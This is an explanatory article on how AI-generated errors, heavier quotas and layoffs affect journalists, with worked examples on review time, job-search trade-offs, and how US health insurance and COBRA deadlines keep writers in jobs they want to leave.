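Freelancer Marco Buscaglia used ChatGPT to help compile a summer reading list for the syndicator King Features, and more than half of the books on it did not exist. The *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried the list. King said it had fired him in May 2025, and Buscaglia called his mistake "a really stupid error on my part", Fortune (2025) reports.

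*At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (Beres and Warzel, 2025) describes Buscaglia's working conditions. He wrote late at night, after a day job editing and proofreading for AT&T. He had seen freelance rates as low as $15 for 500 words. At that rate, a 500-word piece that takes two hours pays $7.50 an hour, and extra time spent checking it lowers the hourly pay. He said of the amount of material clients wanted, "they know that I can't write 48 stories".

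Buscaglia told Beres and Warzel that King had apparently accepted his first draft without substantive changes. Both newspapers blamed King, though each had printed its own logo on the front of the supplement. Neither Fortune nor Beres and Warzel mention consequences for any editor at the three companies.

Editors sometimes accept the blame for AI errors. In 2024, Aaron Pelczar, a new reporter at the *Cody Enterprise* in Wyoming, resigned after a competitor found AI-generated quotations in his stories. His editor, Chris Bacon, called him "a hurried rookie reporter that trusted AI" and wrote that catching the false quotes "was my job", according to Fortune (2024).

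Edwards and Buscaglia lost work over AI they had chosen to use. When McClatchy's own tools made mistakes, the company changed or deleted the text, and nobody has reported that it disciplined anyone. The difference may be due to how serious the errors were as well as who introduced the software, and a few public cases can't establish a rule. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of such mistakes in *AI in journalism*, but the list includes only errors that somebody noticed.

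### Can a person check every piece?

Employers usually answer concerns about errors by pointing to human review. The CSA's information page says that people must review its output before publication, TheWrap found. But in contract talks, McClatchy crossed out a sentence that would have barred it from publishing AI-created content without human editorial review, Columbia Journalism Review reported in January 2026. It proposed adding "substantially" before "created", which would have exempted text that AI had only partly written. In the same talks, it tentatively agreed to human review of material generated from its journalists' reporting, according to The Stranger.

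A promise of review doesn't specify how long the review will take. Suppose a 600-word article has ten facts to check. Reading it once at 240 words a minute takes 2.5 minutes. If each fact takes two minutes to confirm, a full check takes 22.5 minutes. The table compares that with the time available per piece in four cases from earlier sections, assuming one person does all the work.

| Case | Minutes available per piece | Facts checked before time runs out | Minutes left for all other work |
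|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz, one byline on one day | 9 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Gamurs, advertised target | 10–12 | 3–4 of 10 | None |
| Newsquest, reported output | 31–37 | 10 of 10 | 8.5–14.5 |
| Cleveland.com, suburban reporters | 96 | 10 of 10 | 73.5 |

At Quartz and Gamurs, one person could not have done this check on every piece, even with no time spent on prompts, headlines or pictures. At Newsquest, it would barely have been possible. The result depends heavily on what counts as a check. Comparing one of Quartz's many rewrites with its source might take only 15 seconds per fact, in which case a review would take five minutes, less than the nine available.

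That kind of comparison would probably not have caught the brewery error. The January article about the closure was accurate when the *Statesman* published it, so an AI summary could match the article and still be wrong in June. But comparing the sentence with the reporters' notes should have exposed the Swalwell error. The people who checked that sentence had reported the original story, so they should have been the fastest and best-informed reviewers available. Their mistake suggests that knowing the subject helps less when a sentence is plausible enough that reviewers see no reason to check it.

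What happens when output rises but total checking time doesn't? The number of mistakes that reach readers is roughly

**published errors = Q × e × (1 − d)**

Q is again the number of pieces, e is the average number of errors in a draft, and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose a team publishes 50 pieces a week, one draft in ten contains an error, and reviewers have ten hours for checking, or 12 minutes per piece. If they catch 90% of the errors, one error gets through every two weeks. If the team then publishes 100 pieces with the same ten hours, reviewers have 6 minutes per piece. If they catch only 70% of the errors at that pace, three get through every week. Published errors have risen sixfold while output has only doubled, even though the software is as accurate as before and nobody has become careless.

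Staff cuts can have the same effect even if each reporter writes no more than before. By Mills Rodrigo's count, each editor at the *Idaho Statesman* handled copy from an average of 4.5 reporters before the layoffs. The one remaining editor handles copy from eight, or 78% more. Lycklama also told Boise State Public Radio that, earlier in 2026, McClatchy had asked its newsrooms to raise output by 20% while offering a 2% pay rise. If all eight reporters met that target, the editor would have more than twice as much to read as before the layoffs.

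## How hard is it for a writer or editor to find another job?

A writer who dislikes a new quota can look for work elsewhere, but news organisations are still cutting jobs and employers across the American economy are hiring slowly. Freelance platforms, a common fallback, also offer much less writing work than they did before ChatGPT.

A worker's **outside option** is the best alternative they would have if they left their job. For a reporter, that could be a job at another paper, freelance work, or a job outside writing. An editor who demands ten stories a week will soon lose reporters if a nearby paper offers the same pay for five, but may lose none if their alternative is six months without a salary.

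### Comparing staying with leaving

For a writer who would have to quit without a new job lined up, the choice over one year looks roughly like this:

**Stay = W − D**

**Leave = p × J + (1 − p) × U − L**

W is a year's pay in the present job, and D is the sum of money that would make up for its bad conditions. The chance of finding a new job is p. J is what the writer would earn that year if a job turns up, and U is what they would earn if none does. L is the value of the benefits and payments they lose by quitting. Leaving is the better choice when

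**D > W − [p × J + (1 − p) × U] + L**

In an invented example, a writer earns $60,000 a year. If she quits, she has a 70% chance of finding a job with the same pay after three months, which would bring in $45,000 in the first year. Otherwise she freelances and earns $15,000. Either way, she loses $6,000 in benefits. On average, she would end up with $30,000 in the first year, which is $30,000 less than if she stayed. She therefore stays unless she would give up more than $30,000 to avoid another year of bad conditions.

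| Invented example | Chance of a new job (p) | Freelance income (U) | Value of leaving | She stays unless D exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong market | 90% | $15,000 | $36,000 | $24,000 |
| Middling market | 70% | $15,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Weak market | 40% | $15,000 | $21,000 | $39,000 |
| Weak market, less freelance work | 40% | $7,500 | $16,500 | $43,500 |

If her employer raises the quota and she works five more hours a week without extra pay, the 260 extra hours a year are worth $7,500 at her normal hourly rate. That is a large loss for her, but far less than it would take to make her quit in any row of the table. If she could get an equally good job tomorrow, the same loss would probably make her quit.

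Counting only the first year makes leaving look worse than it is, because the benefits of a better job last longer. If the writer expects to earn $60,000 again, with normal hours, from the second year, she can spread the $30,000 loss over two years. Leaving is then worthwhile if avoiding the bad conditions is worth at least $15,000 a year to her. But she still has to pay rent in the first year, and a writer without savings may have to stay even when the risk of leaving would be worth taking over a longer period.

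Most people avoid much of the risk of quitting by looking for a new job before they leave the old one, but an overworked writer has little time to look. CJR's *The reality of layoffs, beyond the national numbers* (2024) reports that María Inés Zamudio, an award-winning investigative reporter in Chicago, had 36 interviews and informational meetings in the months around her 2024 layoff and still had no job at the end of them. If each meeting took two hours, including preparation, all 36 would have taken nearly two working weeks.

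How easily people can find another job also varies within a team. Those whom other employers want most tend to leave first, so a publisher that relies on a weak job market to retain staff may keep most of them and still lose its best reporters.

### Fewer media cuts, but not in news

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that employers in the United States announce. Media companies announced 6,305 cuts between January and November 2026, down 63% from a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). News organisations, which the firm includes in media, announced 2,450 of those cuts, up 9%. The 2024 figures in the table come from the firm's *Challenger Report* (2025).

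| January to November | All media | News only | Media other than news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 14,549 | 4,537 | 10,012 |
| 2025 | 17,163 | 2,254 | 14,909 |
| 2026 | 6,305 | 2,450 | 3,855 |

The big improvement in 2026 therefore happened outside news. For journalists, 2026 has been about as bad as 2025 but much better than 2024.

The trade site Press Gazette counted about 6,000 journalism job cuts in Britain and the United States in 2023 and at least 3,875 in 2024. In *More than 3,000 journalism job cuts tracked in UK and US*, Tobitt (2026) reports at least 3,444 for 2025. About 67% of these, or roughly 2,300, were American jobs, which is close to the Challenger figure for news. Both counts rely mainly on announcements by larger companies, so they miss many small layoffs and every job an employer quietly leaves unfilled.

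Finding work isn't necessarily getting easier as the number of cuts falls each year. Press Gazette's three totals add up to more than 13,000 jobs, and many of the people who held them have been competing for the jobs that are left. Cuts in 2026 have added more experienced people to that competition. *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026) lists a proposal by *The Washington Post* to cut a third of its staff and plans by the BBC to cut about 2,000 jobs, though many of those are not in news.

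Some publishers are hiring. *The Guardian* plans to create about 55 jobs in Britain, the United States and Australia over a year, in editorial and other departments (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian to create 55 jobs in digital and global push*). People Inc, the largest consumer magazine publisher in the United States, cut 226 jobs in October 2025 but said it had hired 320 people over the previous year. Its chief executive said the company needed "many new skills". Reach's new roles in 2025 were largely in video and live news. An editor who has spent ten years on text features may not be a strong candidate for those roles.

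The available jobs may also pay badly. Zamudio turned down contract work at $20 an hour. Full-time, that would come to $41,600 a year, less than even Cleveland.com's AI rewrite job, which started at $65,000.

### Low unemployment, little hiring

The American economy looks healthier than the news business, at least for people who already have jobs. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026). But the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. The government also lowered its estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment fell anyway because about 178,000 people left the workforce (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026).

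Few people are losing their jobs and few are getting new ones. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in October employers laid off or dismissed 1% of workers, close to a record low, and hired new workers equal to 3.4% of the workforce. These conditions are better for people who want to stay in their jobs than for those who have to look for new ones. In November, 28% of the unemployed had been without work for at least 27 weeks.

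The most encouraging figure for writers is the job openings rate, which was 4.6% in October, the highest since May 2024. Openings in professional and business services, a sector that includes advertising and public relations agencies, rose by 108,000 in a month. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, told CJR in 2024 that journalists have many skills that are in demand in other occupations. But employers can advertise jobs without filling them quickly, and the hiring rate did not rise with openings.

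Economists disagree about how to interpret this evidence. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the November report "awesomely strong" and argued that employers could not add many jobs because most people who want work already have it. But employers that short of staff would probably offer bigger raises. Average hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than before.

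About 2.1% of workers quit in October, slightly fewer than in September. Irwin treats the quit rate as a measure of how confident people are of finding another job. The measure is imperfect because contented workers don't quit either, and fear can keep people in their jobs even when they have an alternative. According to data from the research firm Gartner, cited in CXM's *'Job Lock'*, the share of job offers that people accept fell from 85% to 48% in two years.

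None of these figures covers writers separately, because the official survey of openings and quits sorts workers by industry. The closest match is the information sector, which includes newspapers but also film studios and telephone companies. The quit rate there fell by 0.2 percentage points between August 2025 and August 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quits estimated rate and level changes between August 2025 and August 2026*. Any change smaller than 0.6 points is within the survey's normal error. The survey therefore gives no sign that people in publishing have become less willing to quit over the past year, but the sector is too broad to rule it out.

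### Freelancing as a fallback

Many laid-off writers take freelance or contract work while they look for a permanent job. Janice Llamoca, an audio producer who lost her job at Vice in April 2023, was still working from contract to contract 18 months later. She told CJR that friends with years of experience were "still in the same boat".

AI has made freelancing a worse fallback. In a 2025 review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online freelance platforms fell by 20–50% for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, while demand for AI-related skills grew. They also report that novices lost work even in fields where AI mostly helps people do the job.

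If demand for writing on a platform falls by 35%, the middle of that range, and layoffs bring in 10% more writers, each writer gets about 41% less work on average, before any fall in rates. Rates were already low, as Marco Buscaglia's account showed.

Platforms cover only part of freelance writing. Their clients often want short, standard pieces from writers they don't know, which are easier to hand to a chatbot than a magazine feature or work under a long-standing contract with a company that trusts the writer. A reporter with good contacts might therefore lose less work than freelancers on platforms do. But the review came out in September 2025, and the models that clients can use instead of a freelancer have improved a great deal since then, so losses may now be greater.

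AI has affected permanent jobs less than freelance work. The review cites evidence that American companies that adopted AI hired 13% fewer junior employees aged 22 to 25, while the effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%. Freelancers are probably more exposed because a client can just stop posting jobs, while an employer who wants fewer staff has to dismiss people or wait for them to leave. An experienced editor may therefore be fairly safe in a staff job but find little freelance work after leaving it.

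After Sarah Belle Lin lost a local reporting job in New York in 2023, she earned more from three part-time jobs outside journalism, at a music venue, a yoga studio and a running-events company. But she also lost work she cared about, and described stress from the moment she woke up. In the comparison above, a writer with the same attachment to journalism would put a lower value on any job outside it, and would tolerate more to stay.

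### Why news organisations are cutting jobs

Newspapers were cutting jobs long before generative AI. About a quarter of American newspaper jobs disappeared between 1990 and 2008, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and far steeper losses followed. Andy Challenger blamed much of the decline on Google and Facebook, which now collect a large share of the advertising money that used to pay for news.

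Tobitt's list for 2025 includes the reasons that many employers gave for their cuts:

- **Lost search traffic.** GRV Media, a British sports publisher, shrank from about 156 people to 94 and blamed falling traffic from Google. Its monthly audience had dropped by around 65% in a few months.
- **Falling advertising.** The Scottish broadcaster STV cut 60 jobs as its advertising revenue declined.
- **Lost public funding.** PBS North Carolina laid off 32 people after losing federal money that made up 15% of its budget.
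- **New owners.** Hearst bought *The Dallas Morning News* in September 2025. By November it planned to close the copy desk and outsource page production, with the loss of 26 jobs, according to the paper's union.

Writers can also lose their jobs because AI draws readers away from news sites, the problem that McClatchy's chief executive described. An editor who lost his job at *Billboard* in December 2025 said he was not shocked "after a year of watching AI eat into media traffic". One publisher in that position would truthfully blame lost traffic for its cuts, while another might mention only its finances. The free British newspaper *Metro* blamed declining web traffic for cuts in November 2025. Eleven months later, it planned to cut about 60 more jobs to get "back on a sustainable footing" (Tobitt, 2026, *Metro proposes to cut 60 jobs across print and online*).

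Some publishers do mention AI when they cut jobs. *The Telegraph* announced up to 100 job cuts in October 2026 and cited its ambition to become a "global, AI-powered" business (Brooker, 2026, *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs*). That phrase describes management's goal for the company without identifying which tasks software has taken over from the people who are leaving.

A writer's chances of finding another job depend partly on why their publisher is cutting staff. If the cuts are happening because a new owner wants savings, a competitor may want to hire the writer, but the competitor is probably cutting staff too if every publisher is losing readers to search summaries.

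### What counts of AI layoffs measure

Challenger, Gray & Christmas also records the reasons employers give for job cuts. Employers cited AI for 142,393 of the cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2026, about 21% of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). They have cited AI for 214,218 cuts since 2023.

These figures measure how often employers publicly link job cuts to AI, which is far more than in the same months of 2025, when the total was 54,694. They don't measure how many people AI replaced, because nobody checks the stated reason and companies have motives to overstate or understate AI's role. Investors may like to hear that a company is automating, while a union will challenge it.

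The monthly numbers also vary too much to reflect changes in what the software can do. According to CME Group (2026), employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The roughly 17-fold rise from October to November came from announcements by a few large companies, some of whose plans stretch over years. The consumer goods maker Procter & Gamble, which named AI among its reasons, intends to shrink its product supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. CME Group warns that the count doesn't separate immediate layoffs from distant ones, and some announced cuts never happen.

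For writers, the count may miss more job losses than it includes. An agency doesn't announce a layoff when it gives its freelancers' work to a chatbot, and neither does a magazine when it doesn't replace an editor who retires. If a publisher cuts jobs because it lost readers to AI summaries, those cuts will probably be counted under "economic conditions," the most common stated reason in November.

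### Benefits, visas, debt and caring duties

Health insurance is the best-known reason why American workers stay in jobs they dislike, but other ties can make quitting just as expensive.

American states pay unemployment benefits mainly to people who lose a job through no fault of their own. Someone who quits usually has to prove "good cause", and many states accept only causes connected with the work. A drastic increase in workload might qualify, particularly if the writer complained first and gave the employer a chance to fix it. But the state decides only after she has quit, so she gives up her salary before she knows whether she will get benefits.

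American employers that offer severance pay also generally give it to people they lay off, not to people who resign. Federal law doesn't require them to offer it. British law entitles many employees to redundancy pay, but not if they simply resign.

As a result, the threat of layoffs can make people stay longer. Suppose the writer on $60,000 would get 12 weeks' severance if she were laid off (about $13,850), then $400 a week in unemployment benefits for 26 weeks (another $10,400). If she thinks there is a 30% chance of a layoff this year, quitting now means giving up about $7,300 on average. With that added to L in the middling market above, the bad conditions would have to cost her more than $37,300 before she left. Voluntary buyouts remove this incentive, because the employer pays people who choose to go. The Associated Press used them for part of a cut of 60 editorial staff in 2026.

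A foreign writer on an employer-sponsored visa has fewer choices. Someone working in the United States on an H-1B, a common visa for jobs that require a degree, normally has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. The visa allows work only for an employer that has sponsored it, so the writer can't freelance in the meantime. In the formula, U falls to zero.

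Debt shortens the time a worker can search before savings run out. Savings of $9,000 last three months for someone who spends $3,000 a month, but only two and a half if loan payments take another $600. In a Gallup survey that CXM describes, 44% of workers with medical debt in the household said they were staying in an unwanted job to keep their insurance, compared with 21% of those without. Medical debt often goes with poor health, which is also a reason to want insurance, so the debt may not explain the whole difference. Low pay also shortens the search, because it leaves little to save. When *Rolling Stone* laid off the writer Andre Gee in December 2025, he started a fundraiser for his living expenses and said his salary had been too low to build up savings in New York.

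Parents and people who look after a relative have fewer jobs to choose from, since they may need fixed hours, a short commute or permission to work from home. They can also lose the right to family leave when they change jobs. Federal law gives many American employees up to 12 weeks of unpaid family leave, but only after a year with the same employer. A reporter who changes jobs while a parent is seriously ill may have no legal right to time off during the first year.

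## How does health insurance keep American workers in jobs they want to leave?

Almost 157 million Americans under 65 get health insurance through their own or a relative's employer. An American reporter who resigns has to find new insurance and usually pay much more for it, while a British reporter who does so can keep seeing the same National Health Service doctor at no charge. **Job lock** means staying in an unwanted job to keep its health insurance.

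American employers choose their workers' health plan and pay most of the premium, the regular price of the insurance. The *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), a survey of 1,937 employers by the health research organisation KFF, found that insurance for one person costs an average of $9,804 a year. The employer pays $8,132 of that and the worker pays $1,672. A family plan costs an average of $28,303, of which the worker pays $7,471. Most plans also have a deductible, the amount a patient must spend on care each year before the insurer pays for most services. It averages $1,955 for one person.

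About 92% of workers are at firms that offer health insurance to at least some of their staff, but only 55% have a plan from their own employer. A writer who moves to another large publisher may only have to manage a wait for coverage, which can last up to 90 days. One who leaves to freelance no longer has an employer contributing to the cost of insurance.

### What happens to the insurance when someone leaves?

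An employee who leaves usually stays insured until the last day of work or the end of that month. After that, the employee has these choices:

| Option | Who can get it | Deadline | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| COBRA | Staff of employers with 20 or more workers, unless dismissed for gross misconduct | 60 days from the loss of cover or the official notice, whichever is later | Up to 102% of the full premium |
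| Marketplace coverage | Most legal residents | 60 days from the loss of cover, or the yearly enrolment period | Full premium, minus any subsidy |
| A spouse's plan, or a parent's for those under 26 | People whose relative has a plan that accepts family members | Usually 30 days from the loss of cover | Whatever the relative's employer charges |
| Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes | Depends on income and state | None | Little or nothing |
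| No insurance | Anyone | None | Full price of any care |

**COBRA** is the US law that lets many workers keep their employer's health plan after they quit or lose their jobs, normally for up to 18 months. The doctors, the deductible and the rules for claims stay the same. The former employee usually pays the full premium, including the share the employer used to pay, plus up to 2%.

**Marketplace coverage** is health insurance that individuals buy through the exchanges set up by the Affordable Care Act (ACA), the 2010 law known as Obamacare. Since 2014, the ACA has barred insurers from refusing people or charging them more because they are ill.

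Workers who leave a job can miss the deadline for joining a spouse's health plan before they receive a COBRA notice. An employer has 30 days to tell the health plan that someone has left, and the plan then has 14 days to send the notice, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *A Worker’s Guide to Health Benefits Under COBRA*. If an editor left and lost her cover on 31 October 2026, the notice could arrive as late as 14 December, after the 30 November deadline for joining her husband's plan. She would still have until 30 December to choose a marketplace plan and until 12 February 2027 to choose COBRA.

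After choosing COBRA, she would have at least 45 days to make the first payment. If the plan backdates coverage, a healthy person between jobs can use these long deadlines to hold off and pay for COBRA only if they need medical care. An editor who needs an expensive prescription every month will probably want coverage from the first day.

COBRA also has gaps that matter to writers. Someone at a marketing agency with 12 employees has no federal right to it, although many states have similar laws for small firms. COBRA coverage ends early if the employer stops offering any health plan, so it may be no use to someone whose publisher closes. A person who drops COBRA early because the payments are too high generally can't switch to a marketplace plan until the next enrolment period.

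Medicaid is the cheapest option for someone whose income has stopped. Most states offer it to single adults who earn up to about $1,835 a month. In the states that don't, a childless adult with very little income may get neither Medicaid nor a marketplace subsidy. A 2025 federal law requires states to make many adult recipients work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month from January 2027. The law exempts people with serious medical conditions, but they may have to prove they qualify.

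### What would an editor with a chronic illness pay?

Suppose a single 40-year-old editor has a chronic illness and needs enough care to meet her deductible every year. The table uses average prices for 2026 and spreads the deductible over 12 months.

| Plan | Premium per month | Deductible per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's plan | $139 | $163 | $302 |
| COBRA | $833 | $163 | $996 |
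| Marketplace, income $62,000 | $515 | $442 | $957 |
| Marketplace, income $63,000 | $625 | $442 | $1,067 |

The marketplace rows use the benchmark plan, which is the second-cheapest "silver" (mid-level) plan in an area. Its premium for a 40-year-old averages $625 a month, according to KFF figures in Becker's Payer Issues' *States ranked by average ACA benchmark premiums in 2026*. A single person with an income of up to $62,600 can get a subsidy in 2026. Near the top of that range, the editor pays 9.96% of her income for the benchmark plan and the government pays the rest. Above $62,600, she pays the whole premium.

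A marketplace plan has much lower premiums than COBRA but a higher deductible, averaging $5,304 for a standard silver plan against $1,955 for a plan at work. For a worker who uses up the deductible, this difference removes nearly all the saving below the income limit and makes COBRA cheaper above it. If she leaves mid-year, the care she has already paid for still counts towards her deductible under COBRA, while on a marketplace plan she would start again from zero.

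COBRA costs the editor $8,328 a year more than her employer's plan. In the earlier comparison of staying and leaving, that sum is part of L, the benefits a writer loses by quitting. It is more than the $6,000 in total benefits that the invented writer in that example lost. If the editor's plan covered a family, switching to COBRA would raise her monthly premium from about $623 to $2,406.

The result varies greatly with age and location. In most states, insurers can charge a 60-year-old about 2.1 times as much as a 40-year-old, which would raise the benchmark premium to about $1,330 a month. A 60-year-old editor with an income of $63,000 would pay all of it. COBRA would still cost her $833, because employers' plans generally charge the same at every age. In Vermont, where the benchmark premium averages $1,299, an increase in income from $62,000 to $63,000 would cost the 40-year-old $784 a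 month.

A worker's income may still be too high for a health insurance subsidy after she quits, because the subsidy depends on household income for the whole calendar year, including salary she has already earned. An editor on $80,000 who leaves at the end of October has earned about $66,700, so she gets no subsidy for November and December even if she earns nothing more. A spouse's salary counts too. But payments into a pre-tax retirement account lower the income that counts, so someone $400 over the limit can get back within it by contributing $400.

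People with much lower incomes can get cheap insurance. A single person earning about $23,500 pays around $82 a month for the benchmark plan, and silver plans at that income have an average deductible of only $80. A writer whose earnings fall to that level might pay less for insurance than she did at her job. Leaving adds more to the insurance costs of someone who expects to earn a moderate income as a freelancer.

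Freelancers also have to predict that income. The government usually pays the subsidy in advance, based on an estimate, and then checks it against the tax return. The law used to cap what many people had to repay if they had guessed too low, but that cap ended at the start of 2026 (Gaba, 2026, *Navigating TrumpCare 2.0*). If the 40-year-old estimated $62,000 and earned $63,000, she would owe about $1,325 after a full year on the benchmark plan. The 60-year-old would owe about $9,750 in the same situation, so an unexpected payment from a client could cost her more than the client paid.

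### The subsidies that expired in 2025

The income limit returned in January 2026. Congress had enlarged the marketplace subsidies in 2021 and later extended the increase through 2025. During those years, people above the limit could also get subsidies, and nobody who qualified had to pay more than 8.5% of their income for the benchmark plan. Under those rules, the 40-year-old editor earning $63,000 would pay $446 a month in 2026 instead of $625. At $62,000, the required share of income would be slightly lower, and she would pay about $434 instead of $515.

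Before the expiry, KFF's *ACA Marketplace Premium Payments Would More than Double on Average Next Year* projected that a 60-year-old couple with an income of $85,000, just over the limit, would pay over $22,600 more in premiums in 2026, an increase of more than a quarter of their income.

Average premium payments for marketplace plans rose 58%, from $113 to $178 a month, according to KFF's *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* (2026). Payments would have risen further if so many people hadn't moved to plans with lower premiums and higher deductibles. The average deductible rose by $1,027 to a record $3,786. Sign-ups fell by over a million to 23.1 million, and many of the people who signed up never paid. KFF estimated that an average of about 17.5 million people would have paid-up coverage in 2026, down from 22.3 million in 2025.

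Price appears to have driven much of the decline in sign-ups, though the removal of improper enrolments may also have contributed. CMS's *Health Insurance Exchanges 2026 Open Enrollment Report* notes that in 2025 the agency ended subsidies or cover for nearly 1.5 million people whom it had found ineligible or who had been enrolled without their permission. But sign-ups fell by 44% among people with incomes just above the limit. This group made up 3% of sign-ups in 2025 but 27% of the decline, and improper enrolments are unlikely to have been concentrated in it. In New Mexico, where the state replaced the lost federal money, sign-ups rose by 18%. These figures don't show how many people kept a job they disliked because of the price of insurance.

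The average benchmark premium will rise again in 2027, by 13%, according to the consumer guide *Health insurance premium increases for 2027*. Most enrollees won't pay the full increase, because subsidies rise with the benchmark and 87% of those who signed up in 2026 qualified for one. The income limit for subsidies rises to $63,840 for a single person, and the most that subsidised people pay rises from 9.96% to 10.22% of their income. People above the limit have to pay the whole increase, which would take the 40-year-old's unsubsidised premium from $625 to about $706 a month.

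Congress had not restored the enhanced subsidies by early December 2026. *Big Win Sets Up Democrats To Intensify Probe of Trump’s Obamacare Purge* (Appleby, 2026) reports that Democrats are due to take control of both chambers in January. Their leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, has promised an early vote on restoring the subsidies. That will be too late for the 15 December enrolment deadline, according to *Jeffries Promises a Fast ACA Subsidy Vote* (Phillips, 2026), and President Trump could veto the bill. Phillips gives the example of a single 64-year-old whose benchmark premium for 2027 is $19,803 without the enhanced subsidy and would be $5,950 with it. An editor in her position has a strong reason to tolerate quotas for one more year, until she becomes eligible at 65 for Medicare, the public insurance for older people.

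### How many workers say they are locked in?

In the largest recent survey, 24% of workers who relied mainly on an employer's health insurance said they wanted to leave their job but were staying because they were afraid of losing that insurance. In 2021 the figure was 16%. The polling company Gallup and West Health, a group of non-profit organisations that campaigns for lower healthcare costs, questioned 5,660 American adults between 27 October and 22 December 2025. Maese's *One in Four U.S. Employees Locked in Jobs for Health Insurance* analyses the 2,322 who had jobs and relied mainly on an employer's insurance.

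| Group | Share reporting job lock |
|---|---|
| All workers with employer insurance | 24% |
| Women | 30% |
| Men | 20% |
| No chronic condition | 17% |
| At least one chronic condition | 29% |
| Three or more chronic conditions | 41% |
| Medical debt in the household | 44% |
| No medical debt | 21% |
| Household income of $48,000 to under $90,000 | 27% |

The peak at middle incomes fits the subsidy rules, since people with low incomes have cheaper alternatives and people with high incomes can more easily afford COBRA. But 27% isn't much higher than the average, and the income bands are based on household income. Women were also more likely than men to have medical debt and chronic conditions, which may explain part of the gap between the sexes.

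West Health's *1 in 4 American Workers Report Staying in Unwanted Jobs* (2026) gives a margin of error of 2.1 percentage points for the full sample. For the 2,322 workers it would be about three points, so the rise from 16% in 2021 to 24% is probably real. The press release calls this an increase of a third, but it is an increase of half. The 41% figure for people with three or more conditions is less certain because small groups have wider margins of error.

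The whole rise in job lock took place while the enhanced subsidies were in force, so the higher premiums that followed their expiry can't have caused it, though news of the coming expiry may have worried some people in late 2025. The job market is another likely cause. In 2021 American employers were hiring fast, and someone who wanted to leave could often find another job with insurance. In a Gallup poll in May 2026, only 28% of workers thought it was a good time to find a job, the lowest share since 2013, according to Michigan Public's *Staying in a job for the health insurance?*. A worker who can't find another job with insurance may truthfully say that insurance is keeping them where they are, even if the number of vacancies is what changed.

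### Do insured workers actually quit less?

Economists have tried to answer this question by studying what workers do, but they can't just compare those who have employer insurance with those who don't. Jobs with insurance also tend to have better pay, pensions and security, so people would leave them less often even if the insurance were worthless.

In 1994, the economist Brigitte Madrian tested for job lock by comparing two groups of married men with insurance from their own employers: those who could also get insurance through their wives and those who could not. A man with a second source of insurance can leave his job without losing coverage, so if job lock exists, he should change jobs more often. Madrian estimated that job lock reduced voluntary departures among insured men by about a quarter, from 16% a year to 12%.

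Men whose wives have good jobs may differ in other ways, so Madrian used men without employer insurance as a second comparison. Their figures show how a wife's insurance goes with job changes when there is no insurance to lose. The same method works for men and women together:

**Job lock = (B − A) − (D − C)**

A to D are the shares of workers in four groups who change jobs in a year. The figures come from *The Evolution of Job Lock in the U.S.* (Bailey, Colman and Dave, 2022), which draws on a large government survey from before and after the ACA.

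| Workers with | Before the ACA | After the ACA |
|---|---|---|
| A: own employer's insurance only | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| B: own employer's and a relative's | 12.4% | 13.7% |
| C: neither | 15.5% | 14.1% |
| D: a relative's only | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| Estimated job lock | 3.6 points | 5.6 points |

Before the ACA, insured workers with a second source of insurance changed jobs slightly more often than those without one, by 1.3 percentage points. Among workers with no insurance of their own, those covered by a relative's insurance changed jobs less often, by 2.3 points, perhaps because they had more settled lives. The method assumes that having a second source reflects the same settling effect among insured workers, so it adds the 2.3 points to the 1.3 to estimate job lock at 3.6 points. Without job lock, by this estimate, 14.7% of insured workers with no second source would have changed jobs instead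 of 11.1%. Job lock therefore reduced their job changes by about a quarter, the same as Madrian's estimate.

Most of that estimate depends on an assumption about people who weren't at risk of job lock. If a relative's insurance affects the two groups differently for reasons other than job lock, the true figure could be 1.3 points or another number. This is one reason studies with similar data can produce different results.

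The estimated gap was no smaller after the ACA, even though marketplace insurers could no longer turn away people with certain illnesses or charge them more, which should have made it easier to leave a job. Bailey and colleagues found much the same in a second survey, where the gap went from 1.6 to 1.8 points in each round of interviews. The ACA may have guaranteed people a plan without making it cheap enough to replace the one at work. These data appear to come from before Congress enlarged the subsidies in 2021, so we can't tell from them whether the larger subsidies made it easier to leave.

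### Why do the estimates differ?

Chute and Wunnava (2015), in *Is There a Link Between Employer-Provided Health Insurance and Job Mobility?*, followed Americans born between 1957 and 1964 from 1994 to 2010 and concluded that job lock reduced voluntary job changes by 20% a year. They adjusted for pay, pensions, union membership, employer size, industry and occupation. These adjustments should account for much of the tendency for good jobs to come with insurance, but they can't account for all of it, because the data don't record whether a worker has a kind editor or a reasonable workload.

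They also summarise Jonathan Gruber and Madrian's 2002 review of 18 papers. About a third of the papers found a significant effect, a third found none, and the rest gave results that changed with the statistical method. Among the papers that found job lock, estimates ranged from 25% to 50%. That range overstates the typical result because it leaves out the papers that found no effect.

Some of the disagreement comes from studying different people. Donna Gilleskie and Byron Lutz tried to account for the possibility that people who prefer to stay where they are choose jobs with insurance. They found no job lock among married men, but among unmarried men it reduced voluntary departures by 10% to 15%. Researchers also measure different outcomes. Some count only people who quit, while others look at how long people stay with an employer, which mixes resignations with layoffs. That difference would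 matter a lot in an industry like newspapers, where many departures are layoffs.

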